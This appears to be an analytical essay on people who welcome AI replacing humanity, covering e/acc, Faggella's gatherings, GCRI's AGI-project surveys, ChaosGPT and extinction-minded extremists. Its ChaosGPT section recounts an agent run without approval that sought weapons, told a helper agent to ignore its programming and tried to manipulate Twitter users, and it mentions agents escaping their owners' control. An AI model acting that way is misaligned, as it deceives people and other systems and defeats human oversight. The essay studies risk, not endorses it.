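Verdon posts on X under the name Based Beff Jezos. In 2022 he founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, which he describes as a "meta-religion" of faith in the universe's drive toward ever more intelligent systems. Samuel explains in Vox that, in practice, this means people should help the universe by developing advanced AI as fast as possible, even at humanity's expense. The phrase "even at humanity's expense" is Samuel's, and Verdon has written more neutrally that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

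Taken alone, Verdon's sentence expresses the second grade, since a person can have no allegiance to something without wanting it destroyed. The call for speed is closer to the fourth grade, a duty to bring replacement about, because it is a call to act. But the action is building AI quickly, and on Samuel's reading, followers would accept the loss of humanity as a side effect without needing to aim at it. An e/acc engineer who rushed and produced an unaligned AGI would have done so through carelessness.

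Verdon also runs a company, Extropic, that aims to build the world's most efficient computers. Its investors include Garry Tan, who heads the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, and Balaji Srinivasan, who promotes "network states", communities that companies would set up outside the control of existing governments. Verdon's business fits his beliefs more closely than Page's or Sutton's work fits theirs, because someone who thinks intelligence should grow as fast as possible has good reason to build more efficient computers.

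But cheaper computing helps anyone who buys it, including a safety team that wants to run ten times as many tests. Chip companies with no cosmic philosophy compete to make more efficient machines because customers will pay for them, and an investor who had never heard of e/acc could back Extropic for the same reason. If Extropic succeeds, it may well speed up AI development. That would be a good reason for people who want AI to slow down to worry, but it isn't evidence that Verdon is trying to get rid of people.

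The movement's famous admirers are weak evidence too. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", and Tan put "e/acc" in his social media profile. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Verdon on X, "you cannot outaccelerate me", which sounds like a boast and may have been a joke. All of this shows that they like speed. Jasmine Sun, a writer who covers San Francisco's AI scene, told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that many of Silicon Valley's groups firmly believe in technological progress because they credit it with growth and prosperity. People who want faster AI for that reason want it to benefit humans.

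Verdon's principle of developing AI as fast as possible leaves little room for compromise on regulation, because any rule that slows development conflicts with it. Samuel also reports that technology magnates with successionist sympathies have become close to the Trump administration and have cleared the way for an accelerationist programme. Friendship with an administration isn't an act against a particular rule, so it doesn't put them on the third rung. They also have fortunes invested in technology, which would be reason enough to want fewer rules. Verdon belongs on the second rung, organising, because he founded a movement whose creed includes indifference to whether intelligence stays human.

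### Daniel Faggella and the Worthy Successor meetings

Faggella is the most active organiser of the four. In June 2025 he brought about 100 people to a $30 million San Francisco mansion for a symposium on the worthy successor, according to Today's General Counsel's *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity's Future* (2025). In *Perchance to Dream*, Tangermann quotes him as saying that the guests included founders of AI companies worth between $100 million and $5 billion, and most of the important philosophical thinkers on AGI. He was describing his own event, so he probably overstated how distinguished the guests were.

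Faggella also complained that people at the big labs know AGI is likely to end humanity and don't talk about it. He expects the same outcome and wants people to discuss what should come afterwards. Page, by contrast, seems to have thought that free digital minds would almost certainly turn out well. Faggella's view is bleaker, but it gives him a reason to care how AGI turns out, since he can't assume that whatever replaces humanity will be a worthy successor.

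He made his fullest case at the New York meeting in September 2025. Samuel reports him as saying that people could tie all their moral aspirations to 23 chromosomes for eternity, or they could ask "cosmic questions". He said consciousness might be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and compared humanity to a torch that carries the flame but may not be the best torch. If AI could carry the flame much further, and have experiences of bliss that people can't imagine, he said, then perhaps people should let it.

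Faggella's argument supports creating conscious AI far better than it supports replacing people. Even if AI could spread consciousness across the galaxy, people would have to disappear only if the two competed for something they both needed, such as land or energy, and could not share it. The argument also requires the AI to be conscious, and there is no agreed test for that, so people might make way for a machine that felt nothing, and consciousness would end with them.

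The audience applauded loudly, but not everyone agreed. Faggella told Brad Carson, the speaker who wanted AI to remain a tool, that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. Afterwards a couple of dozen guests went for drinks on a hotel balcony, where Samuel heard a range of opinions. Some hoped to upload their minds, which would keep a version of humanity going. A biologist wanted AI to work out the best way to merge with people, and then wanted to "take it off the leash" so that it would control its own evolution and people's. He expected that only a select group of humans would make it through.

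A researcher from one of the major AI companies said it would be all right if no humans survived, because AIs have learned from human text and the human spirit would live on in them. "So on the cosmic level," he said cheerfully, "I'm okay with it."

This remark is more worrying than Sutton's or Verdon's, because the man works at a large AI company and his condition is so easy to meet. Every large language model learns from human text, so a superintelligence trained this way would still carry the human spirit in his sense even if it turned the galaxy into steel bolts. A successionist like him therefore has little reason to fear an unaligned AGI.

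Still, a remark over cocktails is poor evidence of how he behaves at work. He might spend his days conscientiously testing models for dangerous behaviour. Outsiders can't check, because Samuel had to agree to name only the keynote speakers in order to attend. That rule probably made the guests more candid, but it also hides the identities of the people whose conduct would matter most. Connecting his opinion with his work would require records from inside the company.

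Knowing that someone builds AI can't replace such records. The resigned lab employee whom Teslo quotes builds it, though he said his greatest fear was that everyone might die. Samuel's researcher also builds it and accepts that outcome.

It is hard to say whether Faggella wants to slow the AGI race. His podcast, The Trajectory, has a series on governing AGI in which he asks guests how important governance is on a scale from 1 to 10, what it should attempt, what it might look like, and what innovators and regulators should do now. One guest, Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, wants to slam the brakes on the AGI arms race. Another, Aza Raskin, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, argues that new kinds of power set off races to exploit them, and that these races tend to end badly unless the competitors coordinate. But another episode, with Craig Mundie, has "Industry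 First, Regulators Later" in its title.

The guests' opinions are not Faggella's. He has said that AI needs the right amount of regulation, which commits him to almost nothing. He also appeared on the podcast of the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded to reduce the risks from AI. The topics of that episode, *Dan Faggella on the Race to AGI* (2024), included whether humanity should eventually create AGI at all. Someone who wanted any AGI as soon as possible would have little reason to discuss that question or to host a dozen episodes on governance.

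His condition that the successor be worthy also gives him a reason for patience, since a race makes an unworthy successor more likely. This is an inference from his view, and he might not draw it. He could think that delay would also do harm, or that the race will go on whatever he recommends.

There is also some doubt about Faggella's grade, though the third is the safer reading. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026) interprets him as saying that people have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside, which would be the fourth grade. Shapiro used to believe something similar and is not trying to be unfair, but "worthy successor", as Faggella defines it, expresses a conditional preference. Landymore quotes Faggella as saying that the "eternal locus of all moral value" won't be opposable thumbs. That denies humanity a permanent monopoly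 on value but doesn't oblige anyone to end that monopoly.

### What people in the AI industry tell Jasmine Sun

The people who speak on stages may not resemble the people who train models. Sun has tried to learn what researchers at the leading labs think through hour-long, off-the-record conversations about their hopes and fears for AI. Qureshi interviewed her for 80,000 Hours about the results on 4 June 2026.

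Sun asked them what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old who gets Bs at school and doesn't think much about AI. Almost all of them said they had no idea. Most people she knows in the industry expect AI to displace a great many workers within a few years, and she says it isn't uncommon for lab researchers to put the chance that it kills everybody at about 10%. She told Qureshi that if she believed those things about her own work, she probably wouldn't do it.

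Their most common reason for carrying on is that they think AI, if it goes well, will cure diseases, make goods cheap and let everyone live longer and happier lives, a hope that has nothing to do with replacing people. Many also believe that somebody will build superintelligence whatever they do. An Anthropic employee who is frightened of the technology can tell herself that OpenAI, Google and xAI would keep going if her company stopped, and that she can at least make her own product safer. Some want a financial stake in the companies before AI makes their labour worthless.

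These researchers are the comparison group for the test from Petra's case. They don't want AI to replace humanity, but they do this work knowing it could end in catastrophe. So if a successionist does the same work, their beliefs about replacement aren't needed to explain it.

Sun has also met people with what she calls "successionist-lite" views, which she considers much rarer. At a conference workshop, a man told her that everyone there was worried about what would happen to humans after AGI, but he was more worried that "the monkeys", meaning people, would still be running the show. A very influential figure in AI told her on a walk that he was much more interested in what AIs would be doing with each other in a thousand years than in what would happen to humans next year. The first prefers that AI take over, and the second seems not to care much either way. Both were talking casually,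 outside her interviews with lab staff, and Sun doesn't think such beliefs are common in the labs.

Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer who works at Microsoft, describes something similar in Price's essay. He told Price that researchers at dinners and parties often talk as though a "mind virus" makes people favour humans over AI. They apparently suspect parents most, because they think having children makes people too attached to the species. According to the extracts in Slashdot, Lanier thinks that few people hold the belief but that those who do are very influential. Sun and Lanier could both be describing the same small social circle, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had drawn on different people.

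Qureshi suspected that much of this talk was posturing by "tech bros" who like edgy humour. Sun agreed that some of it was, but argued that jokes let people voice things they can't say seriously, and that even half-serious ideas can change how people act. She gave the example of the "permanent underclass", the idea that anyone who fails to get rich before AGI arrives will stay poor for good. Most people who use the phrase don't literally believe in it, but she has spoken to many young workers who tried to join AI labs because of it. A friend doing a doctorate in AI at Berkeley told her that about half of the friend's cohort had decided to finish early to work at such labs.

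Sun's example concerns a different belief. People who fear poverty have an obvious reason to change careers, and the lab will pay them to do it. Someone who comes to believe that AI should inherit the Earth gains nothing in particular by acting on that belief this year. Sun has shown that a half-joking idea can lead people to act when acting also serves their own interests, but not how successionists behave when it doesn't serve theirs.

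A better reason to take rare beliefs seriously is that so few people can build the most advanced AI. Sun gives the example of DeepMind's founders, who were running out of money in the early days because they had no product or business plan and refused to commercialise their work. Venture capitalists turned them down. Luke Nosek of Founders Fund then invested millions of dollars, against the judgement of colleagues such as Peter Thiel, because he believed that AGI was possible and would be the best invention ever. Without him, DeepMind might not have survived long enough for Page to buy it. Nosek's unusual belief helped create a leading lab, and a successionist in his position could presumably have as much influence.

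Sun's main concern is policy. She thinks it is very hard to make progress on safety when influential people don't accept that humans should stay in control of their governments, or that societies can choose which technologies to build. This is plausible for small expert gatherings, where one respected sceptic can take up much of the discussion. It is less clear for legislation, because politicians answer to voters, and hardly any voters want to hand the country over to machines. Successionists could still have some effect through advisers. At the New York meeting, Samuel saw people from think tanks that directly shape the US government's AI policy, though they may have gone out of curiosity.

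The insult "doomer" is probably a bigger obstacle. Sun says it comes mostly from the technology industry's political right, which has linked AI safety with "woke" politics and with earlier attempts to regulate technology. She says it has worked extremely well in Washington. In the start-up world it also makes caution look low-status, which she thinks puts impressionable young people off working on safety. Someone who uses the word because he thinks the danger is nonsense, or because he expects AI to make everyone rich, has the same effect on a safety bill as someone who uses it because he wants humanity replaced.

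Critics can also attribute a view to someone who says he doesn't hold it. In late November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, denied that he or his company supports handing control of humanity's future to AI. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, replies that such support can reasonably be inferred from Amodei's writing, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit. Williams may be right about the writing, but supporting a handover would not make Amodei a successionist who welcomes human extinction, let alone someone who deliberately builds hostile AI.

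### Grades and rungs

The grades below are based on each person's own words where they exist, and the rungs count only acts with a documented link to the view. Page barely qualifies for the ladder by that standard, because he spoke in private and others reported what he said.

| Person | Grade of endorsement | Highest documented rung |
|---|---|---|
| Larry Page | Third, preferring a worthy successor, by Tegmark's account; second, not minding replacement, by Musk's | Speaking for the view, on the word of witnesses |
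| Richard Sutton | Second, on condition that people are holding the universe back | Speaking for the view |
| Guillaume Verdon | Second in his own words; closer to the fourth, a duty to bring replacement about, in Samuel's account of e/acc | Organising |
| Daniel Faggella | Third in his own words; fourth in Shapiro's reading | Organising |
| Unnamed lab researcher in New York | Second, with a condition that any language model would meet | Speaking for the view, in private |

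## The search for projects that aim at unaligned AGI

None of the best-known successionists has gone beyond organising, the second rung of the ladder of acts. But someone who deliberately builds hostile AI could easily be unknown, so it makes sense to look at projects as well as people. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), an American think tank, has twice tried to list every project working toward AGI.

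*A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) counted 45 AGI projects in 30 countries. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) counted 72 in 37 countries. Neither survey reports a project whose stated goal was to displace or harm people. How much this tells us depends on where the researchers looked and what they recorded.

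### How GCRI found the projects

Fitzgerald and colleagues read three years of the field's main journal and conference papers. They searched Google, LinkedIn, the company database Crunchbase and GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and they followed up tips from readers of the first survey. They counted a project as active if it had published a paper, updated its website or shown similar activity in the previous three years. Because there were too many deep learning projects to check one by one, they left out those that worked only on this technique, which is behind today's chatbots, unless the projects said they were trying to build AGI.

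Fitzgerald and colleagues added 39 projects to the list, 26 of which came from widening the search to sources Baum hadn't used in 2017. Baum had missed 25 of the 39 even though they were already active in 2017, and adding these raised the count for that year from 45 to 70. The first survey had therefore found less than two-thirds of the projects now known to have been active then, and most of those it missed were small.

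| Approximate full-time staff | Projects now known to have been active in 2017 | Found by the 2017 survey | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 | 28 | 13 | 46% |
| 5 to 15 | 21 | 12 | 57% |
| 15 to 30 | 15 | 14 | 93% |
| More than 30 | 6 | 6 | 100% |

The true shares must be somewhat lower if both surveys missed some projects. A project to end the human era run by three people on a rented server would belong in the top row, where the first survey missed more than half.

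### What the projects said they wanted

Fitzgerald and colleagues classified each project by what its leaders and staff said its AGI was for. The six possible goals were benefiting humanity, advancing knowledge, making money, helping animals, protecting ecosystems, and "transhumanism", which meant building AGI to benefit advanced biological or mechanical beings, potentially including the AGI itself. A project could have more than one goal. Of the 72 projects, 38 had the stated goal of benefiting humanity, 26 of advancing knowledge, and 5 of transhumanism. Making money, helping animals and protecting ecosystems were each stated goals of 3 projects. The leaders and staff of the other 18 projects hadn't stated a goal clearly enough to classify.

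The scheme had no category for replacing or harming people. The researchers revised their categories as they read, so they could presumably have added one if they had found such a project. They knew of the idea, because they mention de Garis's suggestion that a world of superior machines might be worth creating even if it eliminated humans.

Fitzgerald and colleagues counted only goals that projects stated explicitly. Companies ran 45 of the projects, but only 3 projects said they wanted to make money, and Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledge that others probably wanted to as well. A project would find it at least as easy to leave a hostile goal off its website as a profit motive.

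GCRI also recorded what each project said about safety, and found that 18 were making dedicated efforts to keep AGI safe, 12 acknowledged the problem without doing much about it, four dismissed it, and 38 had said too little to classify. GCRI may have overstated how much projects neglected safety, because a project can work on safety without saying so.

A builder who dismisses the danger of AGI may be careless without intending to build unaligned AGI. Eray Özkural, who runs a Turkish project called Omega, has called the idea of AGI risk "comical". Cerenaut Research, in Australia, complained more moderately that talk of runaway machines distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. Sean Markan, whose small project BasicAI had closed by 2020, accepted that someone could build a very dangerous AI, but wrote that "nobody wants to do that". He may be right, but a search for deliberate builders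 is supposed to test that claim.

In Russia, Ilya Shishkin of the Binary Neurons Network wrote that AI is certainly unsafe and would quickly see through attempts to instil anything in it, after which "there will be no mercy". He hoped it would take pity on poor, orphaned humanity and solve our problems as humanitarian aid. He published his code anyway. His remarks sound like black humour, but if he meant them, he resembles de Garis, who dreaded the machines he wanted to help build. Shishkin's project still doesn't qualify as hostile, because he hoped AI would rescue humanity.

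### Five projects with transhumanist goals

A project to build humanity's successor would most likely be listed under transhumanism, because that category includes AGI built for its own benefit. But the category is very broad, and its five projects have little in common.

Two of the projects aimed to have machines live alongside people. Brain2Bot, a small company in Reno, Nevada, which operated from about 2015 to 2019, hoped to give AGI the intuition and emotions of a living being so that it could be a companion and not just a tool. AGI Laboratory, another small American company, has studied how people should treat sentient AI. It also says it wants to uplift humanity, and it had an active safety programme. Companionship and uplift would make little sense as goals for a company that wanted people gone.

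SingularityNET is an online marketplace where AI programs can trade services. Its leader, Ben Goertzel, who had accused the Extropians of wanting to get rid of humanity, describes it as "for the People (and the Robots!)". GCRI also recorded humanitarian, animal welfare and ecological goals for it. Like de Garis, Goertzel calls his philosophy cosmism, but he insists that "legacy humans" should be free to decide whether to carry on as they are.

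Sigma, a University of Southern California project led by Paul Rosenbloom, tried to combine all the main abilities of the human mind in one program. It had funding from the US Army, Navy and Air Force. In 2013 Rosenbloom told an interviewer that he saw no long-term choice but to take "the ethical high ground", even if this made it possible "that we are eventually superseded". GCRI cites this remark as its evidence of a transhumanist goal. Rosenbloom seems willing to accept replacement as a possible result of behaving ethically, which is close to the second grade of endorsement, not minding it. But he was discussing a distant possibility, and in the same interview he questioned whether superhuman general intelligence was possible at all. The software was for simulating people and explaining how they think.

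NDEYSS (Network Designed to Eventually Yield Sentience and Sapience) comes closest to being a successor project. It consists of code that someone using the name KarjamP put on GitHub, and it had no known staff or funding. Its description looks forward to "an entire race of beings" living in virtual worlds or in robot bodies. But it also promises to copy human minds into machines and make people digitally immortal, which suggests that the project doesn't aim to remove humanity. Nothing GCRI quotes from it calls for humans to be replaced.

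So none of the five declared an aim of replacing humanity with machines. Susaro, another project in the survey, explicitly rejected a similar aim. The small company, led by Richard Loosemore, promised to advance human and planetary welfare "without making humans redundant".

### Laboratories founded since 2020

GCRI gathered most of its data between June and September 2020, before several of today's leading laboratories existed. Anthropic, which started in 2021, says its mission is to help the world make a safe transition through transformative AI. Ilya Sutskever and two colleagues founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and named it after its aim. Under GCRI's scheme, both companies would probably count as humanitarian and active on safety.

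When Musk launched xAI in 2023, he gave it a different mission, to understand the true nature of the universe. GCRI would presumably have classed this as advancing knowledge. The mission doesn't mention people, so an AI could pursue it without caring about them. But Musk argued at the time that a very curious AI would want to keep humanity around because people are interesting. This safety plan is questionable, since an AI could find people interesting and still harm them, as people do with laboratory mice, but it is clearly meant to protect humanity.

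These are famous companies that have to attract investors and staff, so they would be very unlikely to reveal a plan to get rid of people in their mission statements. We can also learn very little from those statements about the small projects that the first survey was prone to miss.

### ChaosGPT

In April 2023 someone announced ChaosGPT, a project to destroy humanity, and put a video of it on YouTube. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* describes the project as a modified version of Auto-GPT, a free program that lets a language model work through a task by giving itself instructions.

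Auto-GPT runs a language model in a loop, whereas an ordinary chatbot answers a message and waits for the next one. The user gives the model a name, a character and some goals. The model writes its thoughts, its reasoning, a plan and a criticism of the plan, and then chooses an action. The program carries out the action and feeds the result back to the model, which chooses the next action. Normally the user has to approve each action, but the developers also provided a "continuous mode" that skips the approval. *Auto-GPT open sourced disaster*, a forum post, quotes their warning that this mode was potentially dangerous and might cause the AI to run forever.

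ChaosGPT's operator turned on continuous mode and cast the model as a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI" with five goals:

1. Destroy humanity.
2. Establish global dominance.
3. Cause chaos and destruction.
4. Control humanity through manipulation.
5. Attain immortality.

The program could browse the web, read and save files, run code, and communicate with other GPT agents. According to Futurism, its first plan was to search Google for "most destructive weapons", write an article about the results, and work out how to include the weapons in its long-term planning. It found the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet hydrogen bomb tested in 1961 and the most powerful weapon anyone has ever detonated.

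According to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023), ChaosGPT then started a second agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, to do more research on deadly weapons. The second agent replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT planned to deceive it and told it to ignore its programming, but the agent still wouldn't cooperate, so ChaosGPT went back to searching Google.

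According to The Decoder, ChaosGPT's plan was to gain the power it needed to get such a weapon by manipulating people on Twitter, while staying within the law. On 5 April it posted one tweet about what would happen if it got a Tsar Bomba and another calling for the elimination of human beings. On 9 April the account started trying to recruit internet celebrities. It had 19 followers when Vice wrote about the experiment. A week later the tweets had a few hundred likes between them, and the video had more than 119,000 views, according to Know Your Meme.

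Reports differ on which model ChaosGPT used, but the evidence best supports GPT-3.5. The Decoder says ChaosGPT ran on GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's official API, the interface it provides for other people's programs. Futurism links ChaosGPT's operator to an attempt to make GPT-4 fully autonomous, but that closely follows Auto-GPT's description of itself. Auto-GPT could also run on the older GPT-3.5, and its instructions on PyPI, a software distribution site, include a setting for using GPT-3.5 alone. The operator's description of the video, as Know Your Meme summarises it, mentions Auto-GPT and the OpenAI API but doesn't name the model.

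The operator hadn't trained the model, whichever one it was. OpenAI had built it and trained it to refuse harmful requests, which is probably why the helper talked about peace. The operator had only given a commercial chatbot the role of a villain and the means to act on it.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* says that ChaosGPT lacked both the intelligence and the means to operate dangerous weapons. Such agents were bad at long-term planning and repeated their mistakes. In a discussion titled *ChaosGPT* on OpenAI's forum, one user pointed out that passwords protect most critical systems, and that the program was no better than an ordinary hacker at getting past them. He thought it was more like a troll. It also depended completely on OpenAI, which could have closed the account at any time.

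### What the operator wanted

The operator was anonymous, and none of these reports includes an explanation from them. Their actions suggest a joke or a publicity stunt. Someone who seriously meant to kill everyone would have had good reason not to film the attempt, and the only account ChaosGPT followed on Twitter was OpenAI's. Jokes about the end of the world were common among people trying out Auto-GPT. In a comment under *On AutoGPT*, an essay from the same month, one reader reported that the most popular trial task was "make paperclips", a reference to a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips uses up the whole Earth to do it.

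Still, the operator may have wanted to warn people, and there is a small chance that they meant it. Vice found the video funny, but a member who posted it to the Auto-GPT community wrote "This is not funny". Futurism worried mostly about the human motives behind the experiment.

There is even less reason to call ChaosGPT successionist. Its operator asked for destruction, domination and an immortal machine, but never suggested that the machine would be wiser or happier than people or would deserve to inherit the Earth. ChaosGPT had a declared aim and some code, but it falls short of the top rung of the ladder of acts because the code sent instructions to somebody else's model and was not an attempt to build AGI. It was probably a hoax or an art project.

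ChaosGPT, one of the first uses of Auto-GPT, does show how readily someone will tell an AI to destroy humanity. The Center for AI Safety connects this with the "unilateralist's curse": when many people can each take an action alone, the most reckless of them decides for everyone. If an AI capable of causing severe harm were publicly available and would obey such a request, only one person would have to make it, possibly as a joke.

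An agent that ran without any owner would be harder to stop than ChaosGPT, which needed both its operator's computer and OpenAI's model. The forum user who compared ChaosGPT to a troll was already modifying a similar program, BabyAGI, to run forever, though he said his version did "good stuff". Another programmer had written a kill switch for Auto-GPT. Agents at OpenAI did escape their owner's control in May 2026, but nobody had released them to attack humanity.

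### How much a clean search can prove

This estimate assumes that GCRI's 72 projects are independent random draws from all AGI projects. If 4.1% of all AGI projects aimed to displace or harm people, the chance that none of the 72 did would be (1 − 0.041)⁷², or about 5%. So with 95% confidence, no more than about 4% of AGI projects have this aim.

The 4% figure is an upper limit, and the real figure could be zero. But 4% of 72 projects is about three, and one might be enough to cause a catastrophe. A much lower rate would also matter if there were many more projects. If one project in a thousand were hostile, there would be a 7% chance of at least one hostile project among 72, and a 63% chance among a thousand.

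The limit of 4% is a little too low because it counts the 18 projects without a classifiable goal as if GCRI had ruled out that they aim at unaligned AGI. If we count only the 54 that stated a goal, the limit rises to 5.4%. The projects also weren't all independent. Goertzel led two of them, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences ran another two. If this overlap reduced the 72 to the equivalent of 50 independent projects, the limit would be 5.8%, even if GCRI had ruled out that aim for all 72.

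A worse problem is that hostile projects have a reason to hide, so the projects GCRI found are not a random sample. If, for example, three hostile projects existed and each had a 30% chance of being noticed, the chance of missing all three would be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%. Someone who had thought three such projects as likely as none should then lower the probability of three from 50% to about 26% after a search that found nothing, which is a substantial drop but still leaves plenty of doubt.

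The 30% is invented, and GCRI's results suggest how far off it could be. The first survey found 46% of the small projects now known to have been active at the time. If hostile projects were as easy to find as those, and stated their goal, the chance of missing all three would be about 15%. But hostile projects might state their goal as rarely as company projects state a profit goal, which only 3 of 45 did. If all 45 had one, the detection rate was 7%, and a survey with that rate would have an 81% chance of missing all three hostile projects.

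The search is also weaker because Fitzgerald and colleagues searched only in English. They did find Shishkin's Russian website, but they warn that they are especially likely to have missed projects working in other languages. They list five projects led from China and three from Russia. There could well have been more in both countries, and the search might have missed a hostile project that published only in Chinese.

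Some projects also stay out of sight for a while for innocent reasons. Six of those active in 2017 had no public website until later, possibly because they were protecting commercial ideas, and Fitzgerald and colleagues suggest that about as many were invisible in 2020. An engineer secretly weakening safeguards inside a respectable laboratory would be even harder to detect with a survey, because the laboratory would already be listed as having a humanitarian goal. ChaosGPT became known only because its operator advertised it. If someone had run the same program in private, probably nobody outside OpenAI could have noticed.

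On the other hand, successionists often want an audience. Someone who believes that humanity has a duty to build its successor may be proud of trying, and a serious attempt has to attract money and skilled staff, which is difficult without telling anyone what it is for. Large projects are also hard to hide. Baum's first survey found all six of the projects now known to have had more than about 30 staff in 2017. GCRI's results are therefore fairly good evidence that no big, openly hostile AGI project existed in 2020, but much weaker evidence about a few people working quietly.

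## How often other people who welcomed human extinction acted on it

GCRI's surveys could easily have missed a few people working quietly. Another way to guess how many there might be is to ask what share of other people who thought humanity should end tried to bring that about. This requires knowing how many people held the belief and how many acted on it, and we don't have both counts for any group that wanted extinction. These groups can show what the belief has led people to do, but the best available rate comes from research on a different kind of extremist.

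### People who want humanity to stop having children

The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement (VHEMT), founded by the American activist Les Knight in 1991, wants people to stop having children so that the rest of nature can recover. It rejects violence and coercion, as Torres (2016) notes in *Agential Risks*, a study of who might want to destroy the world. Supporters can do everything the movement asks by staying childless, and many may well do so. VHEMT's supporters could therefore often act on their belief without hurting anyone, so the relevant rate here is how often people try to impose extinction on others.

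Antinatalists believe it is wrong to create new people because anyone who is born will suffer. David Benatar, their best-known philosopher, and most other antinatalists reject violence, according to Torres's 2025 Truthdig essay *A Tale of Two Extinctions*. Pro-mortalists go further and think it is better to die sooner than later. Efilists, whose name comes from "life" spelled backwards, want an end to all sentient life, including animals.

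We can't tell from these labels alone whether someone approves of killing. Pozzoli (2025), in *Murder of the Universe?*, describes pro-mortalists as people who may approve of suicide but oppose harming others, while Torres thinks some of them would justify murder.

Efilists are the closest match to people who would deliberately build hostile AI, because they want an outcome that almost nobody would consent to. In the Truthdig essay, Torres writes that they would not hesitate to press a button that erased the world. Pozzoli found that several prominent efilists had justified violence, played it down or called for it. Reddit's efilism forum had rules against violent speech, though Pozzoli suspects the moderators partly wanted to avoid trouble with Reddit. Until May 2025, nobody had linked efilism to an extremist attack.

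### The Palm Springs bombing

On 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus, a 25-year-old Californian, detonated a car bomb at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, killing himself, injuring four other people and destroying the clinic's building. *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*, a June 2025 press release from the U.S. Department of Justice, attributes the attack to pro-mortalism, antinatalism and opposition to "pro-life" ideology. The department described this as the belief that nobody should be born without their consent and that it is best not to exist.

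Prosecutors alleged that Daniel Park, a 32-year-old from Washington state, shared these views and sent Bartkus large amounts of a chemical for making explosives. Park also stayed at Bartkus's house for two weeks, and the two spent time "running experiments" in a garage. Park died in jail on 24 June, and the medical examiner ruled it a suicide, according to Kent Reporter's *Kent man charged in fertility clinic bombing died by suicide*. His case therefore never came to trial.

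Ideology may not have been the main cause. ASIS International quotes Brian Levin, who founded a centre for the study of extremism, as saying that the antinatalist movement condemns violence and that Bartkus sounded like a hopeless, unstable young man who used an obscure philosophy to justify his own death. Gizmodo reported that a moderator of several antinatalist forums also condemned the bombing and called the philosophy explicitly non-violent. Levin could well be right about the despair, but most people in despair never attack anyone. Bartkus's beliefs at least helped him pick the target. He said in a recording that he chose a fertility clinic because it symbolised the promotion of birth.

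He doesn't seem to have thought the bomb itself would bring extinction much closer. The Intercept (2025) reviewed a manifesto attributed to him, in which efilism has to win people over before "we can finally begin the process of sterilizing this planet". He tried to livestream the attack and said he wanted people's attention. The embryos survived because the clinic kept them at another site.

In September 2010 James Lee took hostages at the Discovery Channel's headquarters near Washington and demanded programmes about reversing civilisation. He wanted people to stop having babies. Police shot him dead after several hours of negotiation. Like Bartkus, he wanted an audience and had no plan that could have killed everyone. Torres treats him as an exception among radical environmentalists, most of whom have been peaceful.

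Nobody knows how many efilists there are, so we can't calculate a reliable rate of violence from the one bomber. Torres guesses that there are a few hundred. *Was ‘efilism’ the extreme ideology behind the Palm Springs fertility clinic bombing?* (Baxter, 2025) reports that Reddit's efilism forum had more than 12,000 members before Reddit banned it, and that Reddit's antinatalism forum had more than 230,000. Forum members include critics and people who visited only once, while Torres's guess may leave out efilists who keep their views to themselves. The two figures for efilists differ by a factor of about forty, so any rate would depend mostly on which one we used.

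### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, got much further with weapons than any efilist has. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) reports that Aum's leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that the group had to set off the coming apocalypse and that he would emerge from it as a new Christ. The group ran for seats in Japan's parliament, lost, and turned to violence. It sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and a machine for causing earthquakes.

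Most of these programmes failed. In 1993 members sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo, but they had grown a harmless vaccine strain and nobody caught the disease. They did make sarin, a nerve agent, and killed several people with it in Matsumoto in 1994. On 20 March 1995 they released it on the Tokyo subway and made thousands of people ill. Torres puts the deaths at 12 and Kallenborn and Ackerman at 13. The toll has stood at 14 since a woman died of her injuries in 2020.

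Aum wanted a catastrophe its own people would survive. According to Torres, it taught that a third world war was coming and that only people with great karma, or with Aum's protection, would live through it. Kallenborn and Ackerman count the group as existential terrorists, but their definition covers a global collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. They also mention RISE, a group that planned to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few enlightened revolutionaries.

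Other groups have sought only their own deaths. In 1997, 39 members of Heaven's Gate killed themselves because they believed they would then board a spacecraft following a comet. Torres found no notable group that had tried to kill everyone, including its own members.

We can't get a useful rate from Aum either, because its leaders chose the targets and most of its followers knew nothing about the weapons. The number who took part reflects Asahara's orders more than how often such a belief moves someone to act.

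### A rate from a different kind of extremist

The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko have tried to measure the gap between extreme opinions and extreme acts. They studied jihadist terrorism, which is unrelated to human extinction, but pollsters had asked people whether they supported it and police had counted arrests. *Understanding Political Radicalization* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2017) describes opinion and action as two separate pyramids, each with fewer people toward the top.

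| Level | Opinion pyramid | Action pyramid |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Doesn't care about the cause | Does nothing for the cause |
| Second | Believes in the cause but doesn't justify violence | Takes legal political action |
| Third | Thinks violence for the cause is justified | Breaks the law for the cause |
| Top | Feels a personal duty to take up violence | Breaks the law in ways that target civilians |

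A person can skip levels in either pyramid, and can be high on one and low on the other. Some people join a violent group because they love a member or want revenge or excitement, and adopt its ideas later.

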